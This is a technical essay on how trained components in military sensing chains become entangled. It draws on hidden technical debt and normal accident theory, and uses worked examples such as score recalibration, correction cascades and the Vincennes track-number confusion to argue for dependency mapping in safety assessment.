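# Entanglement and hidden feedback loops in machine-learning pipelines for weapon sensing

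## Sensing chains, hidden technical debt and normal accidents

A sensing chain is a sequence of components that turns signals from a radar, camera or other sensor into an identified target track, which records where an object is, how it moves and what it is. Air-defense batteries, warships, combat aircraft and surveillance drones depend on such chains, whether a person or a machine makes the final decision to fire. Engineers used to write each component's rule by hand. For some components they now use machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the component until its outputs fit examples the engineers have collected.

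Training changes how the parts of a sensing chain depend on one another. In 2015, Google engineers described how trained components become tied together in ways that neither the code nor the interfaces show. They called the resulting build-up of maintenance work and risk hidden technical debt. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in 1984 that unplanned interactions between parts make some accidents inevitable in certain kinds of system, and he called these normal accidents. Anyone judging whether a sensing chain is safe to field has reason to consider the two ideas together, given that American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

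### One return through the chain

When a radar pulse strikes an aircraft, a little of its energy returns to the antenna. The antenna also receives echoes from hills, rain, waves and birds, which radar engineers call clutter, and the receiver adds electronic noise. Signal processing sorts all this energy into cells, one for each combination of distance, direction and speed toward or away from the radar.

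The detector receives those cells and identifies which of them contain an object. A conventional detector compares the energy *x* in each cell with the average *m* of the cells around it, and reports a detection when *x* is greater than *αm*, where *α* is a factor chosen by the designer. Raising *α* reduces the number of waves reported as aircraft but makes the detector miss more faint aircraft. The detector outputs a short list of positions, speeds and times, sometimes with a score for each detection. In most designs it passes on nothing else, so no later component can recover an aircraft that it missed. A trained detector for camera images does the same job on pixels, drawing a box around each region that resembles an object in its training examples and attaching a score.

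The tracker receives these lists, one per scan, and links the detections that come from the same aircraft. It predicts where each known object should be at the next scan, searches near that point for a detection, and corrects its estimate. The size of the correction depends on the error the designers expect from the detector. A detection that matches no existing track may start a new one, and the tracker drops a track that goes too long without detections. For each track, it passes on a track number, a position, a velocity and a margin of uncertainty.

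The classifier assigns a type, such as airliner or missile, to a detection or a whole track. It may use the shape of the echo, a patch of the image or the object's movement, and it passes on a label with a score. With cameras, one trained model often detects and classifies in a single step, so the order given here is only a convention.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) provides a different kind of evidence because it depends on the aircraft's cooperation. An interrogator sends a coded radio challenge to the tracked aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A valid answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer establishes little, since the transponder may have failed, the crew may have switched it off, or the aircraft may be civilian and lack military equipment.

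Sensor fusion receives tracks, labels and IFF results from several sensors, often on several platforms. It determines which tracks describe the same aircraft and combines them into one estimate. When two reports agree, the combined estimate is more certain than either alone, provided that the reports are independent. The fused track then goes to a display, where an operator sees a symbol with an identity attached, or to an engagement component that ranks threats and recommends or starts an engagement. The cells, the scores and the factor *α* are no longer visible at this stage.

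Researchers have trained components for much of this sequence. A survey, *Deep Learning-based Techniques for Integrated Sensing and Communication Systems* (2025), lists target detection, target parameter estimation and target classification among the radar stages where engineers already use deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. *Integrated Detection and Tracking Based on Radar Range-Doppler Feature* (2025) combines detection and tracking in one method. When a single trained model does both, there may no longer be a separate list of detections for a tester to inspect. The IFF exchange itself gives a model little to learn, because a coded reply either matches or does not. But engineers could train the components that interpret a missing reply, match tracks in fusion or rank threats before an engagement.

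### Where trained components are known to be in service

The public evidence is strongest for images. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017, began with the narrow task of partly automating object detection and classification in drone video. *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, states that a satellite-image classifier needs tens of thousands of labeled images for each class of object. It also cites a former official's recollection that Maven kept a team of 400 people just to label data. Much of that data showed deserts and the vehicles common there, so success elsewhere would take additional work, even with the same models and sensors.

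Maven has since grown from a detection project into a general platform. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quoted the Pentagon AI chief as saying that the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data. A month later, Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that the Marine Corps had opened the system to all its commands and organizations. Neither report establishes which of the platform's functions run on trained models, or what a given command does with the output.

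Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe a comparable product, MetaConstellation, from the American software company Palantir. It gathers data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and other sources, and uses computer-vision models to detect and track vehicles and structures in the visual data. Some of this description comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often seem to repeat the company's marketing without further scrutiny.

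A system can be in service without working well. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early American military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. The Intercept published a companion version as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. But casualty totals alone are not enough to establish that a detector is at fault, because civilian deaths may also rise when commanders order more strikes or loosen the rules for them.

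There is less evidence for radar. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) addresses how to estimate a trained detector's performance as conditions change and no correct answers are available. This is a sign of active research, which is still some way from a fielded weapon. Public sources from 2025 and 2026 do not establish whether any weapon in service uses a trained component to interpret IFF replies, to fuse tracks from several radars or to decide on an engagement. The reason, according to Wood and colleagues, is that states may classify many aspects of military systems or publish them only in part. For the more secret ones, Wood's team had to extrapolate. An outsider therefore cannot count the fielded chains in which several trained components feed one another. An assessor with access to the design can, and should not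 take the lack of public evidence as reassurance.

### Hidden technical debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe the long-term consequences of moving quickly in software engineering. When a team takes a shortcut, later changes take longer than they should. Taking on this debt can be sensible. The team reduces it by tidying the code, improving the tests and deleting what it no longer needs.

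Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, argued that machine learning adds a kind of debt that these repairs do not address. Most of the team had set out the idea in a 2014 workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*. Ordinary software stays manageable because engineers put boundaries between components. Each component has a defined output for a defined input, so engineers can change its internals without affecting the others. They cannot draw that boundary cleanly around a trained component, because they use machine learning precisely when they cannot specify the desired behavior without data. The component's behavior depends on the data it receives, and much of that data comes from other components. The debt is therefore in the connections between components, and reviewing any one component's code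 will not reveal it.

Entanglement means that changing one input or component changes how the others behave. If the distribution of values in one of a model's inputs changes, the model may use all its other inputs differently, and adding or removing an input can have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and apply it to training settings, thresholds and data selection as well. They also point out that a model trained on a miscalibrated signal will probably have adapted to the error, so silently correcting the signal disrupts the model. This applies directly to sensing. Suppose a detector places every aircraft slightly too far away, and a tracker has learned to compensate. An update that removes the detector's bias makes the tracks worse, even though every test of the detector alone shows an improvement.

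A correction cascade begins when engineers have a model for one problem and need to solve a slightly different one. They can do this quickly by training a small second model to correct the first model's output. A team might adapt a desert vehicle classifier to snow this way. Once several corrections are stacked, improving any one model can make the whole system worse.

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. An example would be a mission-planning tool that reads a classifier's scores from a log file. If the classifier's owners recalibrate the scores for good reasons, they can cause errors in the planning tool, which is used by an office they have never dealt with.

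A direct feedback loop exists when a model influences the selection of its own future training data. If analysts label only the video that a detector has flagged, the objects it misses never enter the next training set. In a hidden feedback loop, as Sculley and colleagues define it, two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. Improving the product system changes what users click, which changes the review system's data and therefore its behavior. The trading models of two investment companies can affect each other in the same way, even if they share no code. In a sensing chain, the term covers any path by which a component's output affects its own later input without the designers noticing.

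All of this rests on Google's experience with web systems. Sculley and colleagues report no experiment and do not say how often such ties cause failures. They concede that technical debt has no strict metric. The most dramatic loss in the paper is the $465 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code, which is a hazard of any old software.

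Whether this experience transfers to weapons depends partly on how often the components change. A web company can update its models whenever it likes, whereas a defense ministry can freeze a version, test it and forbid changes, which would prevent many of these effects. Ministries may not keep to this, however, because according to CSIS, models perform poorly in the field without frequently updated training data and need constant retraining and redeployment. Weapon sensing also looks harder than the web because an advertising system records within seconds whether a user clicked, while a radar crew may never find out what an unidentified track was.

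### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984; enlarged edition 1999) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures there. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced correct but misleading readings, the operators made matters worse by following their training, and over half the core melted.

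Perrow explains such events by two properties of a system. The first is how its parts interact. Linear interactions occur in the expected sequence of production, or are at least easy to see. For example, nobody plans for a crane to drop its load on a boiler, but an operator who sees it about to happen understands at once what will follow. Complex interactions are either unintended, or intended by designers but so rare that operators have forgotten them, and the people in charge cannot see or quickly understand them.

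His example is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, and leaked through a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The two subsystems were independent of each other and were merely close together.

Perrow treats complexity as a matter of degree and holds that most interactions in any system, even a complex one, are linear. Sophisticated technology does not make a system complex in his sense. He classes the production of F-16 fighters as linear, though he calls it anything but simple. By the same standard, having many components or advanced electronics does not make a sensing chain complex.

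The other property is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps run in a fixed order, and there are few safety margins beyond those designed in. A loosely coupled system leaves room to pause or improvise. Coupling and complexity vary independently. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, while a university has many complex interactions but is loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher.

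Perrow expects system accidents in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. In a system accident, several failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that nobody anticipated and spread before anyone can intervene. Component failure accidents are far more common and are preventable. In these, one part fails and may cause others to fail, but along a path that the designers could foresee. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, distinguishes the two only by whether the designers anticipated the interaction between the failures.

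Perrow does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* or the *Exxon Valdez* as normal accidents, because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. "Normal" refers to the character of the system, not to frequency, and he calls system accidents uncommon, even rare. Safety researchers dispute how widely the theory applies, and *Beyond Normal Accidents* proposes an alternative to it. The theory is intended to cover weapons. Perrow's article names weapon systems among its examples of complex and tightly coupled systems, and his chart of the two properties includes military early warning, which is a sensing task.

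### Perrow's marks and Google's debts

The article lists eight marks of a complex system. Most of them have a near relative in the Google paper, even though Sculley and colleagues do not cite Perrow. A rough pairing, with a possible instance of each in a sensing chain, looks like this:

| Perrow's mark | Nearest item in Sculley and colleagues | Possible instance in a sensing chain |
|---|---|---|
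| Feedback loops | Direct and hidden feedback loops | A detector's output decides which video analysts label for its next training |
| Common-mode connections | Shared input signals that couple otherwise separate systems | Two classifiers learn from the same faulty labels |
| Interconnected subsystems | Undeclared consumers | A planning tool reads classifier scores from a log |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Entangled settings and hand-set thresholds | A new detector makes the tracker's old threshold wrong |
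| Indirect information | Outputs reduced to bare numbers, with no record of the model behind them | The operator sees a symbol and no trace of the echo |
| Limited understanding | Behavior that comes from data and that nobody can fully specify | No engineer can state the classifier's rule |
| Limited substitutions | Supporting code that ties a system to one software package | Replacing the detector means rebuilding much of the chain |
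| Proximity | None | Several sensors share one mast or power supply |

The pairing is suggestive but easy to overstate, because only feedback loops that nobody intended, or that the crew has forgotten, fit Perrow's definition of a complex interaction. The article lists feedback loops without qualification, yet a tracker is a feedback loop by design, since each estimate steers the search for the next detection. A loop that engineers planned, documented and tested will not baffle anyone as the tanker fire did.

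The shared term "tight coupling" can also mislead, because it has two meanings. Sculley and colleagues write that undeclared consumers create "a hidden tight coupling", meaning that a change to the model will very likely affect whatever depends on it. For Perrow, tight coupling means that there is little time or slack in which to intervene. Suppose a monthly update degrades a planning tool. The model and the tool are tightly coupled in Sculley's sense but loosely coupled in Perrow's, because the staff have weeks to notice the fault and undo the update. In the middle of an air-defense engagement, the same dependency may leave only seconds to intervene.

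One can also argue that training adds no new kind of failure. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply normal accident theory to AI. They hold that autonomous weapons raise the danger of normal accidents because the potential harm is so much greater, but they see no new kinds of failure in such weapons. Their short passage on weapons does not examine how trained components depend on one another, which Sculley and colleagues identify as the source of the problem.

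Designers of weapon systems add cross-checks, in which a second component or a person judges the same object separately to catch the first component's errors. IFF is checked against the classifier, a second radar against the first, and the operator against the display. Perrow's book gives grounds for caution about such additions. It cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, on common-mode failures, in which one cause disables or misleads several components at once. Hagen found that redundant components, which were engineers' main remedy for these failures, were also their main source. Sculley and colleagues make a related point about combined models, which often work because the models' errors are uncorrelated. Improving one model can lower the accuracy of the whole if its remaining errors resemble those of the others.

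An assessor therefore has to judge whether the hidden ties between trained components are complex interactions in Perrow's sense or design faults that a careful engineer would have foreseen. The assessor also has to judge whether the chain's own cross-checks can detect these ties or depend on them.

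## Mapping who uses each component's output

An assessor has to find the dependencies in a sensing chain before judging them. The interface documents list what each component is intended to send and to whom, so they omit undeclared consumers. The assessor's first job is therefore to map the dependencies in the system as built and as crews use it, and to compare that map with the interface documents.

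### Drawing the map

The mapping starts with a list of outputs, which is usually longer than the designers expect. A detector's intended output may be a set of bounding boxes, but it also writes scores and a log, and people or other components may use any of these. The entries below are invented but typical.

| Output | User in the documents | Further user a trace might find | What the reader may not know |
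|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around objects | Tracker | Archive that supplies training images | The detection threshold in force that day |
| Confidence score | Operator's display | Tool that ranks targets | The model version and its calibration |
| Track number | Sensor fusion | Crew members who refer to an aircraft by number | How long the number belongs to that aircraft |
| Identity label | Operator's display | Other ships on a data link | Whether IFF, a classifier or a person supplied it |
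| Log file | Maintenance staff | Planning tool | Which software wrote it |

For each output, the assessor looks for every machine, program and person that uses it. Network records show which machines receive a message, and file and database logs show which programs open a stored copy. Neither will show that a sailor read a number off a screen and repeated it over a voice circuit, so the assessor also has to watch crews at work and ask them which outputs they rely on.

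Designers are a poor substitute for crews as a source for this mapping. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, recounts the failure of a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the 1991 Gulf War. A timing error made the battery's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran, and an Iraqi Scud missile got through and killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long without restarting it.

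The last step is to find everything that depends on each component, directly or indirectly. The assessor lists the direct users of the component's output, adds the users of their outputs, and repeats until no new users appear. Sculley and colleagues call the combined result for all components the transitive closure of all data dependencies. They include it among the questions a team should ask to gauge its technical debt, and they want it to be easy to check automatically.

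The assessor should compare the direct links in the two maps before comparing the closures. Suppose the documents show the classifier feeding sensor fusion, which feeds a ranking tool, but the ranking tool also reads the classifier's scores directly. The ranking tool depends on the classifier in both closures, so comparing only those would miss the undocumented link. The closures show how far a change can spread. They also reveal feedback, since a component in a loop appears among its own downstream users.

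Even a careful map can be incomplete. For example, a program that runs only when a radar fails will not appear in a month of peacetime logs. Assessors can look for missing users by withholding one output at a time on a test system, in each of its operating modes, and noting what stops or changes. They also have to update the map when software or crew practice changes.

### Why compilers do not find these links

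In ordinary code, the programmer's tools do much of this mapping. A call to a function in another part of the program includes the function's name. If someone deletes or renames the function, the compiler, which translates the program, or the linker, which joins its parts, typically reports an error at every place that still uses the old name. These errors give the engineer a list of the function's users.

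A program that depends on another component's data may not name that component anywhere in its code. A program that reads the fourth column of a file, for example, identifies the data only by the file's location and the number four. The compiler can check that the program handles the value as a number, but not where the value came from. Engineers could replace the classifier that writes the column with a different model, and the program would still compile and run. According to Sculley and colleagues, the lack of tools for tracing data dependencies makes it far too easy to build long chains of them that are hard to untangle.

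Google built one such tool for its advertising models. Engineers annotated their data sources and model inputs, and automated checks confirmed that every dependency was annotated and that the full dependency tree could be traced. This approach works best where one organization controls all the code. A sensing chain may combine one company's radar, another company's display and a data link shared by several countries, so no single check is likely to cover them all.

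An output value alone is hard to interpret. Sculley and colleagues list plain numbers among the warning signs of a badly designed system, and argue that a prediction should carry information about the model that produced it and how others should use it. A bare 0.9 might be a probability, a similarity to some stored example or a threshold, and it might come from this year's model or last year's. A reader who guesses wrong gets a plausible result and no error message. Sculley and colleagues also observe that, without barriers, engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is most convenient, and a score already in a log is easy to use.

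### A score with two users

A classifier might give each track a score between 0 and 1 for "military aircraft". Its designers meant the score for the operator's display, as a rough guide to how far to trust the label. Later, another team builds a tool that ranks tracks by threat. This tool is an undeclared consumer of the scores. It reads them from a log and adds each one to an urgency value that rises as the aircraft gets closer.

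The classifier's owners then discover that it is overconfident, because only 70 percent of the objects it scores at 0.90 are military. They recalibrate it, so that 0.90 becomes 0.70 and 0.60 becomes 0.55. Suppose track A is a military aircraft some distance away and track B is an airliner descending toward a nearby airport.

| Track | Urgency | Old score | Old total | New score | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
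| A, military aircraft | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| B, airliner | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1.05 |

The airliner is now at the top of the threat list, though neither aircraft has done anything new. Tests of the classifier alone would miss this, because its scores now match reality better and still put A above B. The fault occurs when the tool adds the score to another quantity, which the ranking team had tuned to the old scale. A fixed cutoff would be just as fragile. If the tool ignored every track scoring below 0.80, the recalibration would remove the military aircraft from the list.

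With a map, the classifier's owners would have known whom to warn before they changed the scale. The map would not have fixed the ranking tool's method, which was already doubtful because it added an uncalibrated score to an urgency value.

### The track number aboard USS *Vincennes*

People can misread a system's output even when it involves no machine learning. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving toward them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the seven minutes between detection and impact, and the tapes show that the airliner was climbing throughout.

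They also show that its track number changed. At 06:47 GMT, *Vincennes* reported the aircraft as track 4474 over Link 11, a radio data link that warships use to share tracks. A minute later, the frigate USS *Sides* reported the same aircraft as 4131. The computer aboard *Vincennes* correctly matched the two reports, kept 4131 and sent a message dropping 4474. At 06:51, the British warship HMS *Manchester* joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the southeast. During the next minute, someone at a console on *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds. The number now referred to the strike aircraft, which was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots.

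A data link uses a track number as the address of a shared record and routinely reuses free numbers, but a crew uses the number as the name of an aircraft. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, describes how this difference could cause a misunderstanding. In Cox's version, Captain William Rogers asked about track 4474, and the ship's combat information center answered that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of a US Navy jet approaching its carrier, but Rogers thought the answer described the aircraft coming toward him.

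The official investigators did not treat the renumbering as a cause. They concluded that a "track crossover problem did not occur", because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. They suggested that the petty officer who falsely reported a descent may have confused range with altitude, or passed on ranges that listeners took for altitudes. Medical specialists suggested that, under stress, he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected.

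The investigators' reason is narrower than their conclusion because it covers only the new number, 4131. Cox's account depends on the old one, 4474, which was assigned to two aircraft in succession. A crew member who remembered 4474 could have been misled even without a duplicate on the link. The ship's report after the shootdown also gave the target's speed as 445 knots, which is suggestive because it is close to the friendly jet's 448 and well above the airliner's 380 or so. The investigators do not discuss this match in their opinions.

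Other evidence counts against Cox. The investigation's timeline contains no such question from the captain. It also records 4474 leaving the ship's system forty seconds after the five-second look, which by the investigators' timing was before the captain began to hear of a descent. This may be impossible to settle, because the Navy could not recover the console actions of the captain and his two main advisers from the tapes. Five years later, *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, still examined the swapped numbers as one possible explanation. The renumbering is best treated as a real hazard that may or may not have contributed to these deaths.

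Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one item had settled the decision to fire. General George Crist of Central Command wrote that the last report of descent "may have been pivotal", in an endorsement that the U.S. Department of Defense released with the investigation report.

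The investigators did trace the F-14 identification to a different value whose source had been lost. An operator had pointed his IFF equipment at the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, and for almost 90 seconds it kept receiving signals from the area around the runway. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, which the operator attributed to the airliner. The ship's main computer, which tied every IFF reply to a track, had recorded only a civilian code for the airliner. Crowe did not think this error was critical either, because the crew would have continued to presume an unidentified aircraft hostile. The investigators still recommended finding a way to make the equipment follow the selected track.

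Given this case, an assessor's map should also count people as users of an output, and each entry should state when and for what object the value is valid.

### The Army's command-and-control prototype

Today's networks connect many more producers and readers. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a US Army platform, links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defense company Anduril leads its development, with Palantir among its partners. NGC2 carries the outputs of sensing chains. For example, a photo caption in Breaking Defense (2026) describes a March 2026 exercise that fed continuous aerial surveillance into the platform.

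On September 5, 2025, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, signed an internal memo on the early NGC2 prototype. Reuters quoted the memo in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025): "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorized user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system did not log what users did. It also hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious code flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws awaiting review. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau also quoted a complaint that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

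The Army and the companies disputed how much this still mattered. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said the team had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said no one had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, who supervised Chiulli, presented the memo as part of a process that was working. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports his statement that the process had helped the program office and the vendor sort through the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place". Prototypes normally have flaws, and the purpose of such a review is to find them.

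The memo was about spies, intruders and leaks, but the missing log matters for accidents too. If anyone on the platform can read everything and there is no record of who did, an assessor cannot trace outputs to their users. There is no indication in the published accounts that one application had misread another's data, so the episode is not a known case of harm from an undeclared consumer. It is unclear from the published replies whether the platform now keeps such a log.

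By the summer of 2026, the system had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Officials said that every application now went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the operational system. These are improvements, but a code scan looks for flaws in a program and does not show who relies on the program's output. In one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it. This is sensible security, but it also cuts off everyone who was using that application's data, and without a dependency map nobody can tell in advance who that will be.

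### Restricting, registering and tagging

Preventing undeclared use can help keep the map accurate. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions or strict agreements on the service a producer owes its consumers. This is difficult because armed forces want to share sensor data as widely as they can. "Data is the new ammunition," Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, a senior Army officer for networks, said in GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*.

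Crews have safety reasons as well as tactical ones to share tracks. In 1988, the regional commander who approved the *Vincennes* engagement had no usable real-time data link, and the investigators concluded that he could not have checked the ship's information independently. The captain of USS *Sides* judged the aircraft to be an airliner but, according to Cox, did not pass this on because he assumed that *Vincennes* had better information. More recently, Air Force Times (2025) reported that the Link 16 data network had "noticeably degraded" in the weeks before the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet in December 2024. A rule that keeps a second crew from seeing a track may exclude the only people who would have identified the aircraft correctly.

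Access restrictions can also defeat their purpose. A unit that cannot open a feed will ask one that can to forward it or read it aloud, and then no log will record the dependency.

Registration is a less restrictive option that lets any cleared user read an output, but only under a recorded name. Subscribing can create the record automatically, and the producer then knows whom to warn before a change. The Army has begun to build something of this kind. When it set a common data standard for NGC2 in June 2026, it announced that the company Raft would work on "data and services registries", according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). A registry of available data helps people find it, but the registry must also list subscribers to help an assessor. Even then, it would miss anyone who gets the data from a subscriber.

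Tagging a score with its meaning, source, model version and time lets even a program three steps away check whether the scale has changed. But older data links have fixed message formats with little room for extra fields, and a receiving program can discard or ignore the tags. Designers also have to decide what happens when a tag does not match. If the ranking tool rejects every score from an unfamiliar model version, a routine update could leave the crew with an empty list during an attack. It would be safer to keep showing the tracks, mark the ranking as unreliable and alert the crew.

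Registration and tagging together fit the military aim better than broad restrictions because they keep the data available and show who uses it. Restrictions still make sense for a few intermediate values, such as raw classifier scores, that are easy to misread and could influence a decision to fire. Other units rarely need these values if they can get the finished track with its identity and uncertainty. If a consumer does depend on a raw score, the consumer's owners can ask for a frozen version until they have tested the new one.

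None of these measures would reliably catch a crew member who asks about an aircraft by a number it no longer has. That problem needs simpler rules. A dropped track number should stay unused for as long as the supply of numbers allows, and every answer about a track should include its bearing and range as well as its number. An officer who asked about 4474 and heard "110 miles, southeast" would have known at once that it was the wrong aircraft.

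## Testing what a change to one component does to the rest

A dependency map shows which components a change can affect, but not how. A complete map would have shown the owners of the recalibrated classifier that the ranking tool used their scores. They would still have had to run the tool on the new scores to learn that the airliner would move to the top of the list.

### How later components absorb earlier errors

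Sculley and colleagues' slogan for entanglement, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is too strong taken literally. Recalibrating scores does not affect a tracker that never reads them. But entanglement arises in ordinary ways, even when engineers are careful.

Suppose engineers build a detector that often misses small aircraft and reports too many objects over the sea. They then tune a tracker on its output, so the best settings suit both real aircraft and this detector's mistakes. For example, the tracker may wait longer before dropping a track, to bridge missed detections, and require more evidence before starting a track at sea. Next, the engineers train a classifier on the resulting tracks, so its behavior depends on the quirks of both earlier components. Nobody decided on these dependencies or wrote them down. When a better detector replaces the old one, the tracker and classifier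 are still tuned to the old one's output.

Correction cascades make this worse. Suppose a detector places aircraft 60 meters too far away in rain and 40 meters too far away in dry weather. Engineers notice the error in rain first and add a small model that subtracts 60 meters. Dry-weather positions are now 20 meters too near, so another team adds a model that adds 20 meters in dry weather. The errors cancel, and the chain works. The table shows what happens in dry weather when someone then tries to improve the chain.

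| Change | Detector's error | First correction | Second correction | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +40 m | −60 m | +20 m | 0 |
| Fix the detector | 0 | −60 m | +20 m | −40 m |
| Retrain the first correction for dry weather | +40 m | −40 m | +20 m | +20 m |
| Remove the second correction | +40 m | −60 m | 0 | −20 m |
| Fix the detector and remove both corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each individual repair is reasonable but makes the positions worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. The team can escape only by changing several parts at once, which is difficult if the parts belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues suggest giving the original model the inputs it needs to tell the cases apart (here, a rain measurement) so that it learns the corrections itself. The alternative is to build a separate model for each case, and either option requires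 the work that the quick correction postponed.

### An old confirmation rule and a new detector

Values that engineers set by hand can also go out of date when a component changes. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a person-tracking system for small drones in which the detector was replaced. On footage with no people in it, the old detector produced 3.29 false detections per frame at a score threshold of 0.3, and the new one produced 0.34 at the same threshold. The replacement was an improvement, but it made a threshold of 0.3 about ten times stricter, and a different replacement could have made it looser.

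An invented example shows how such a change passes through a tracker. The tracker confirms a track when the detector reports an object at the same place in at least 3 of 5 consecutive frames. If the detector reports something there with probability *p* in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of confirmation is

*P* = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The terms cover exactly three, four and five detections. The team now installs a more sensitive detector and leaves the rule alone.

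| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a real object in one frame | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a false detection at an empty place in one frame | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Real objects confirmed as tracks | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Empty places confirmed as tracks | about 1 in 12,900 | about 1 in 1,660 |

The tracker's false tracks become almost eight times as common when the detector misses half as many objects as before but its false detections rise from 2 to 4 percent. The detector's owners may think this is a fair exchange if they look only at the detector's results. A false track needs at least three false detections, and doubling the chance of each one multiplies the chance of three by eight. A chain that watches 100,000 places would go from about 8 false tracks in five frames to about 60.

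The new detector is still worth having, but it was a mistake to keep a rule that suited the old one. If the team changes the rule to 4 detections in 6 frames, the tracker confirms 98.4 percent of real objects and about 1 empty place in 27,800. Both figures are better than the old chain's, although the tracker now needs at least four frames to confirm anything, instead of three.

All of this assumes that false detections come and go at random. They may not, because a neural network that mistakes a rock for a vehicle in one frame will probably do so in the next, when the rock looks almost the same. In the extreme case, 4 percent of empty places produce a false detection in every frame and the rest never do. The detector's false-detection rate is still 0.04, so a test that counts detections frame by frame gives the same result as it would for random errors. But the tracker now confirms 1 empty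 place in 25, exactly as if it had no rule. Even a small share of persistent errors can cause most of the false confirmations. If a tenth of the false detections come from places that produce one in every frame, the tracker confirms about 1 empty place in 225.

Checking detections across several frames can remove many false alarms, but some may remain. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a system that watches for fire and smoke. Requiring confirmation over time cut its false alarms from 13 of 25 harmless clips to 1, and it still caught 23 of 24 real events. Most of those false alarms were evidently brief. *Multiframe Detection via Graph Neural Networks* (2024) tested a method that links weak detections across frames. In one test it produced 14 target tracks and 3 false ones, which, according to the paper, may have resembled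 real targets in how they carried over from frame to frame.

The test result therefore depends heavily on how the tester adds errors. *TrackFish3D* (2026), on tracking schools of fish, reports that tracking accuracy fell by 23.5 points when testers deleted 20 percent of the detections and added a similar number of spurious ones, placed at random in each frame. This is a fair test of random noise, but it provides little evidence about clutter that stays in place. An assessor of a sensing chain should ask for recordings of real clutter with enough consecutive frames to show which errors persist.

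### Whether retraining the later components is enough

When a team replaces a detector, retraining everything after it may not solve the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that upgrading one model can make a later model worse, even after retraining the later one. They call this a self-defeating improvement.

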